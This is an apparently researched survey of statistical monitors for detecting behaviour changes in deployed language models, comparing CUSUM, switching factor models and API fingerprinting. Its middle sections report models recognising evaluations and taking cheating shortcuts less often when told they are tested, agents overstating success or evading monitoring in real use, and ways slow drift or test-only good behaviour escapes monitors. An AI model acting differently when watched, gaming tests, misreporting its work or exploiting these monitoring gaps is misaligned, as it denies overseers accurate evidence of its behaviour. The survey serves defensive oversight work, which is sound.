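Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned by asking one another questions. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that kept changing. Agents that held on to their old answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, but their behaviour never settled.

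The researchers summarised all the agents' replies as one number per round and set alarm limits around its usual value. When they calculated the limits from rounds 100 to 300, the agents' ordinary learning kept setting off false alarms. Limits calculated from the latest 200 rounds adjusted as the agents changed and avoided most of the false alarms.

They then made one agent replace many of its answers with a planted phrase. The moving limits detected this behaviour when it built up over 10 rounds. When it built up over 800 rounds, the summary number mostly stayed within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the sudden change.

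Helm and colleagues also prove that if the baseline covers the last w rounds, a lasting shift can raise the chance of an alarm for only w rounds, because after that the whole baseline comes from the shifted system. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, while one with a fixed baseline accumulates legitimate changes until it gives a false alarm. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every harmful drift. Their proofs assume that rounds are independent when nothing is wrong, which wasn't true even in their own simulation.

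A company can still run both kinds of monitor, using the moving baseline to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to measure the total change since it approved the system. Someone then has to decide whether that much change is acceptable.

Another option is to divide the panel of metrics. In the simulation, accuracy on the permanent questions stayed nearly perfect with both kinds of memory. So a fixed baseline makes sense for metrics that learning shouldn't affect, such as the refusal of dangerous requests, and a moving one for metrics that should change as the world does, such as answers about current prices. Helm and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

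### Can a more flexible model follow the drift?

Urga and Wang list several alternatives to regimes, including loadings that change smoothly and loadings that take a small random step each round. These describe an adapting assistant better, but they have no second regime whose probability could cross a threshold. The result is an estimated path for the loadings, and the company has to decide how much movement should raise an alarm. Tonight's estimate also has to use earlier rounds, so it lags behind the system.

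Transition probabilities that vary over time help when a supplier speeds up its releases, but the benefit is small in a large panel. If the monitor's assumed probability of a change is ten times too low, the alarm needs an extra 2.3 nats of evidence, which is less than half of what 20 independent metrics provide in one round. Urga and Wang's theory for the loadings doesn't require a Markov chain. Time-varying transition probabilities can't help with drift, because they change how readily the filter moves between regimes, not the regimes themselves.

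### When the scores stay the same

Some AI models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Suppose an update makes an assistant careless with its users but doesn't change how it behaves in tests. The test scores then have the same distribution before and after the update, so the likelihood ratio is 1 in every round and each round provides 0 nats of evidence. More metrics, more rounds or a better algorithm can't help, because the scores contain no information about the change.

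If the change shows in only some of the tests, the delay depends on where. Here are the results for the 20 independent pass rates, each based on 200 items:

| Where the 2-point drop shows | Items affected | Nats per round | Rounds to reach 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 metrics | 4,000 | 5 | usually 2 |
| 2 of the 20 metrics | 400 | 0.5 | about 12 |
| A tenth of the items in every metric | 400 | 0.05 | about 120 |
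| The same tenth, scored as a separate metric | 400 | 0.5 | about 12 |

A drop that appears in only a tenth of the metrics leaves the monitor with a tenth of its information. If the drop instead affects a tenth of the items in every metric, each pass rate falls by only 0.2 points. Information depends on the square of the drop, so the monitor keeps only a hundredth of it. Grouping the affected items into one metric makes the alarm ten times faster, with no extra grading. The company doesn't know in advance which items will be affected, but it can group its tests by how closely they resemble real use.

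### How often do models recognise tests?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

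This measures what a model can do when someone asks it directly. Other studies look for signs that a model considers the question on its own, and the rates vary widely:

- For 2025, Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. They also cite Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.
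- Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model used a high level of reasoning.
- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a rate of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic counted a transcript only if the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice.

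These figures come from tests that differ in method and definition, so they don't form a trend. Chinese models have also developed evaluation awareness, going from almost none to nearly the level of US models within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. If a model rarely says it suspects a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't tell the difference.

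### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A system can behave differently when tested, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Some runs included a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

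| | Shortcut rate without the sentence | Shortcut rate with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A monitor compares versions, so a gap between test behaviour and real behaviour does no harm if it is the same for every version. In this experiment, the gap differed between versions. The newer version improved by 23 points without the sentence and by 46 points with it, so a panel of obvious tests would have made the improvement look twice as large. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

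*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six handled these situations less well in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. An update that changes a model's guesses about the purpose of a test could therefore set off an alarm even if the model's behaviour with users stays the same.

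*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests that recognising the tests had made the model look better behaved. But suppressing a feature can have other effects, and the result doesn't show how the model behaves with real users.

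None of these studies appears to report an update that changed a model's behaviour in real use while its test scores stayed the same, so nobody knows how common this worst case is. Most of them measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, not how this affects its behaviour. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives neither the size nor the direction of that effect. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even indirect measures of awareness, such as what a model writes in its reasoning, need checking against data from deployment.

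### Tuning to the metrics

A developer can hide a change from the panel even if the model does not distinguish tests from ordinary use. If the developer trains on the monitored tests, or adjusts a new version until its scores match the old ones, the panel's scores can stay flat while other behaviour changes.

Choosing between versions by their scores can have a milder form of the same effect. If a developer tests ten equally good candidates on the 20 pass rates for one night, the highest score will be about 1 point too high on average, which would hide half of a 2-point drop. The extra point disappears the next night if it comes from luck in sampling the replies, but it lasts for as long as the battery is used if the chosen version happens to suit these items.

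Tuning a model to a test can improve its behaviour outside the test. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI built evaluations from the failures it had seen, and found that improving the model's scores on them also made it safer in real use. Even so, once a developer has trained a model against a test, the score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Tests that the developer keeps out of training are a better check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of prompts meant to bypass the model's refusals, half of them written by an automated attacker that had not contributed to the training data. A monitor should score such items separately, because averaging them with other items could hide a drop in score that occurs only on them.

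### Switches that depend on the errors

The ordinary Markov-switching model assumes that random errors in the scores don't affect when the regime changes. That assumption fails if a supplier withdraws a version after a night of low scores, because some low scores are just bad luck. The withdrawn version's record then ends on an unlucky night, which makes the version look worse than it was. Econometricians handle this with endogenous-switching models, which estimate the correlation between the errors and the switches and correct for it.

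An endogenous-switching model can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of the scores the same. Urga and Wang's theory already allows the regimes to be correlated with the errors, but it still requires the regimes to have different loadings. An endogenous-switching model also needs regimes that look different to estimate that correlation. If the scores follow the same distribution throughout, every possible correlation fits the data equally well.

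The model also describes switches from one round to the next. A system that recognises tests can behave differently in an evaluation than it does with users on the same night, but the panel records only the evaluation behaviour.

### Scoring real use

The most direct remedy is to score a random sample of real conversations each night and add the results to the panel. This avoids a separate test that the model could detect, but it adds noise because users' requests change over time.

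Detecting a change in a rare behaviour takes a large sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. If one of these rates doubled to 4%, it would take about 760 scored sessions to gather 6 nats of evidence for the change. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 10,000 sessions, more than the whole study.

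A developer can also test a new model on real conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model respond to them. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Using real conversations makes tests more realistic, but they may contain traces of the model that originally took part. Li and colleagues found that such traces affected judgements of whether a transcript was a test, even after another model had rewritten several of the latest replies.

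Even realistic conversations don't entirely remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A comment on *Predicting LLM safety before release*, the online discussion of OpenAI's method, notes that models also mention being tested during real use, for instance when a tool returns an error. If a model treats some real users as testers, it may behave differently with them too.

Outsiders have fewer options. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get data from real use because the conversations are private. Published system cards can't replace that data, because OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different cards generally aren't comparable.

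### Secret and rotating tests

Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to them. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers also filter details of specific evaluations out of the training data, but says the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Neither measure stops a model from recognising that an unfamiliar prompt looks like a test. An outside monitor also has to replace its questions regularly, because it reveals them to the supplier every time it sends them.

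Replacing tests interrupts the record that the monitor depends on. Suppose the company replaces 2 of its 20 metrics each month. If the monitor ignores the new metrics for the ten nights or so it needs to estimate their averages, its information falls from 5 nats per round to 4.5 for a third of each month, which is a small loss. Estimating the loadings takes about forty nights, so a full switching factor model would always have between two and four metrics with unreliable loadings. Replacing metrics therefore disrupts a simpler monitor that tracks only average scores less than it disrupts the full model.

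## How does it compare with other monitors for deployed language models?

Cheaper tests, which cost a fraction of a cent, can detect that a provider has changed the model it serves, but they don't show whether the change matters to users. Simple sequential detectors such as CUSUM do track behaviour, and are as fast as the switching factor model when both have the same information. The factor model's main advantages are that it accounts for movement shared across the scores and can recognise a regime it has seen before.

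A served model can change without its behaviour changing in ways that matter. For example, a move to new graphics processors may alter its outputs slightly without affecting anyone. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) makes this point about commercial drift detectors. After an alarm, a company still has to decide which changes are relevant to its application and how much deviation it can tolerate.

### Has the served model changed?

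Along with each reply, some providers return the logarithms of the largest probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. These log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* therefore describes a statistical comparison of an earlier and a later set of responses:

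1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Do this several times for each set.
2. Average each token's log probability within each set, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic.
3. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time. The share of shuffles that match or exceed the real value is the p-value.

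Step 3 is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the order of the responses doesn't matter, so the real split should look like a random one.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 variants of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They used ten responses per set and reported the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one (0.5 for random guessing).

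| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost, sampling hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Model equality testing checks whether replies from the same set resemble one another more than replies from different sets do.

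The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the difference in their overall accuracy may be due to chance, though the difference in their cost is not. Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the benchmark needed one in 16 to be removed and model equality testing needed half.

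The researchers monitored 189 real endpoints hourly, each time comparing the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They flagged a change if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details.

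Nobody can calculate this rule's detection delay or false-alarm rate without confirmed dates. The rule should react most strongly 24 hours after a sudden change, when one window contains only data from after the change and the other only data from before it. Its high threshold also makes it less sensitive than the laboratory results suggest.

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it with the old model. And an alarm doesn't reveal the cause. On one endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

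### Tests that need only the reply

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid needing log probabilities by looking for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability. They call these prompts border inputs.

The method uses a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. If the leading token's raw score is g above its rival's and the temperature is τ, the leader's probability is

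1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)).

When two tokens tie, g is 0 and each appears half the time. If an update raises one token's raw score by 0.05, its probability at a temperature of 0.01 goes from 50% to 99%. On an ordinary prompt, where the top token might be ahead by 1, the same update has no visible effect.

Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and later check each with three new replies. A single prompt would be weak evidence, because when two answers are equally likely, three replies all agree a quarter of the time. The chance of such agreement on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

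On variants of nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. At that price, the next-best method that uses only replies reached 0.61. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the replies matched the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule, and Together AI's public change log confirms one of these changes, in which the company had redirected an old Mistral model to an entirely different one.

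*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares the text itself, measuring features such as word count and emotional tone in thousands of replies. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In one experiment, the researchers added a line to a model's system prompt calling it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and an instruction to ignore that line. Individual book reviews looked normal, but over 3,000 reviews the average tone score fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A line calling the model the happiest ever also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but the direction of the second would have misled anyone guessing at its cause.

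Dima and colleagues also mixed texts from two OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts per collection, word count distinguished 97% of pairs whose mixtures differed by 3 percentage points, but none that differed by 2. Combining all the features distinguished no pairs at 3 points, because the correction for multiple tests outweighed what the weaker features added. Xie and Siegmund found the same problem when few streams change. The rates of exactly zero are suspicious, though, because a test at the 5% level flags about 5% of pairs of independent samples by chance. The paired collections probably shared most of their texts, so the data in a real monitor would be noisier.

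New tests of this kind keep appearing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, proposes one for relays, which are services that pass users' requests on to a model.

These studies also give a rough value for q, the chance of a change between rounds, which the switching model needs. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The border-input study found eight changes in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. For nightly testing, these rates put q between 0.002 and 0.007. Many of these changes may not affect behaviour, and most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so q for a particular product could be quite different.

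### How CUSUM works

As a formula, CUSUM's running total after round t is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of round t).

The example below uses the earlier threshold of 8.5 nats, which allows a false alarm about once in 5,000 rounds at most.

Take the 20 independent pass rates from earlier, which an update lowers by 2 points each. Their average has a variance of 0.4, so a night on which it is d points below normal supplies (2d − 2)/0.4 = 5(d − 1) nats. Here are six invented nights, with the update just before night 5:

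| Night | Points below normal | Evidence, in nats | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −8.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | +7.0 | 10.5 |

CUSUM raises the alarm on night 6. Without the reset to zero, the total would be −13.5 after night 4, and the good nights would delay the alarm.

Given the same evidence, a switching filter with a 1% chance of change per round would put the probability of the new regime at about 0.27 on night 5 and above 0.99 on night 6, so it would raise its alarm on the same night as CUSUM. Any difference in speed between the two therefore has to come from how each one obtains the likelihood ratio. A company can also feed the factor model's likelihood ratio into CUSUM, which would then account for common movement in the scores.

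Several related detectors don't need an explicit likelihood. Page–Hinkley adds up deviations from the average and raises an alarm when the sum has moved too far from its lowest or highest point. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent scores more weight. ADWIN splits its recent data into an older and a newer part, and discards the older part when the two parts' averages differ too much.

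### Sequential monitors on language-model data

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* shows how much the likelihood matters. With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the real detectors were far slower than the theoretical minimum of 1.3 tokens:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM assuming normal distributions | about 41 | not given |
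| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

These average delays exclude the onsets each detector missed, just as the recession test's average excluded 1990. If each miss is counted as the longest possible delay, the averages are between 56 and 66 tokens.

Most of the gain came from a better score. Replacing the linear score with the nonlinear one cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, while adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score cut it by only another 4.5. The paper proves that a CUSUM using an imperfect score has a delay of roughly log γ divided by the information the score captures. The neural network captured 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats per token.

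The switching factor model also assumes normal distributions, so it has a similar weakness. The assumption should be less of a problem for pass rates averaged over 200 items than for features of single tokens, but a company should check it on quiet rounds before relying on the probabilities.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports that in 100-turn conversations, three models' accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, too soon for a detector to have collected data from a normal period. Metrics that need no answer key gave little warning, so a panel made up of them would have looked normal. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies even rose from 0.94 to 0.98, because the model had settled into consistently wrong answers.

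The study then removed this early collapse by giving the models a verified summary at each turn, and made the tasks harder partway through. Its original CUSUM detected the resulting declines in only 6 of 18 conversations for one model and 1 of 18 for another. A revised version, designed after the researcher had seen the data, detected them in 13 to 15 of 18 conversations for each of three models. But on Llama 3 it also raised an alarm in 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty had not changed.

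A simple bound explains part of the difficulty. If a window contains n independent right-or-wrong answers, the smallest drop in accuracy that a test can reliably detect is

(z_(1−α) σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of one answer before and after the drop, and the z values depend on the acceptable false-alarm rate α and the required detection rate β. For 20 turns of one conversation at 80% accuracy, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the smallest drop is 24 points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces it to 5. By the same formula, a nightly battery of a hundred independent pass rates, with 200 items each, could detect a uniform drop of 0.7 points.

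*Who Drifted* puts a strict limit on false alarms by treating monitoring as a series of bets. A stake starts at 1, and each new score g multiplies it by 1 + λ(m − g), where m is the usual average score and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score arrives. If the average score hasn't fallen, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If m is 0.5, λ is 2 and every score is 0.45, the stake grows by 10% each time and reaches 20 after 32 scores. Real scores vary, which slows the growth.

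The paper applies this method to replies that people have already graded and an AI judge keeps rescoring. The method detected an unannounced change of judge version in all 60 runs. On streams without a change, repeating an ordinary significance test after every score gave false alarms 75% of the time. A carefully tuned Page–Hinkley detector kept false alarms under control but found the real change in only 8% of runs. To monitor the product itself, the paper runs a separate bet for each combination of topic and quality score. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline in quality in one topic.

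Xie, who makes the general case for such monitors, suggests linking each alarm to a response, such as human review, switching to a fallback system or suspending one feature. Xie adds that a change of regime may invalidate the error guarantees calibrated on the old system, so the company may have to rebuild them. The company needs to know what changed to choose the right response, and a single score rarely shows this.

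The hidden Markov model of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues is closer to the switching factor model, but it has no alarm. It estimates reliability, such as a 13% to 15% chance that the next 20 tasks all succeed. From its estimates, a move from the state with 95% success to the one with 66% would provide 0.41 nats of evidence per task, so an alarm set at 6 nats would take about 15 tasks. The weaker state lasts only about 21 tasks on average, so the alarm would often come when that state was nearly over. Shuffling the order of Claude's results should destroy any persistent state, yet it only widened the interval for the reliability estimate from 0.218 to 0.228, which is another reason to doubt these states.

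### The monitors side by side

| Monitor | Access needed | Data needed before the first alarm | Delay | Control of false alarms | Shows which metrics moved | Recognises a return to earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | About 6 days of hourly requests | About a day | High threshold, rate unknown | No | Yes, with stored responses |
| Border inputs | First word of replies | Often under 1,500 requests per border input, then 50 replies to each | At least 4 days in the live study | Four-day rule, rate unknown | No | Yes, with stored replies |
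| Text features | Full replies | Thousands of texts | One batch of texts | 5% per test, more if repeated | Only features such as length | Yes, with stored texts |
| CUSUM | Test scores | Enough quiet rounds to learn the usual average | log γ divided by information per round | Average run length | Only with one total per metric | Only a return to the baseline |
| Betting method | Test scores, plus human grades to check the judge | A baseline from earlier scores | Hundreds of items in the study | Caps the chance of ever giving one | Yes, by topic and score | No |
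| Hidden Markov model of reliability | Right-or-wrong results | A long series of tasks | Not measured | None | No | Yes |
| Switching factor model | A panel of test scores | About 40 rounds of each regime | 1 to 12 rounds in the examples with known regimes | Probability threshold, which needs checking | Yes, after more rounds | Yes |

The eigenvalue monitors described earlier need 50 to 100 quiet rounds from the old regime but no data from the new one.

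Stored responses from log-probability tracking can serve as a cheap fingerprint of a model version, because the permutation test can compare any two sets of responses. A company that keeps ten responses from every version can check whether the provider has restored an old one. New hardware can also change the fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the version is new. The factor model identifies regimes by behaviour, so it would assign two different models to the same regime if their scores followed the same pattern.

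With any method, identifying the affected metrics takes longer than detecting a change across all of them. If a hundred independent pass rates each drop by 0.71 standard deviations, one round is enough to raise an alarm. Testing each metric separately, with a 5% chance of any false finding, requires a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors. The company then needs about 37 rounds of the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in a given metric. The factor model can't avoid this delay, because it has to estimate each metric's new average or loading from the same data.

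### A cheap test first, then the panel

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends its method as a first check that triggers closer investigation. A company could run it every hour and start its behavioural tests as soon as the check detects a change. At the paper's prices, ten fresh requests cost about a sixtieth of a cent, so even sending all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

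The lightweight alarm can speed up the factor model's filter by raising q, the prior probability of a change in each round, much as a release calendar would. At 0.86 changes a year and nightly testing, q is about 0.0024, and the filter needs 7.4 nats of evidence to reach a probability of 0.8 that behaviour has changed. If half of the lightweight alarms turn out to involve a known change in behaviour, setting q to 0.5 after an alarm reduces the requirement to 1.4 nats. With 20 metrics whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, that shortens the delay from about seven rounds to one or two. It saves no time with a hundred independent metrics, because a single round then supplies 25 nats.

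For behaviour the company hasn't seen before, the main benefit is knowing roughly when the model changed. The company can then label the rounds before and after the change, as it would with stored versions, and doesn't need the EM algorithm.

*Who Drifted* tested a similar arrangement within a single monitor. A cheap AI judge scored every item, and an expensive judge checked a larger share of them as evidence of a decline built up. This method cost 21% to 28% as much as using the expensive judge on everything, but it detected declines more slowly. On the faintest decline, it did no better than having the expensive judge check a fixed share of items at the same cost.

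The cheap test can also miss important changes. A safety filter that blocks finished replies may leave the first token of a harmless prompt unchanged, and a test run through the API won't detect a change to the product's system prompt. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a test sending one request an hour would have reached a misconfigured server only about once every five days. The company therefore still needs to run its behavioural tests on a regular schedule, with extra rounds when the cheap test raises an alarm.
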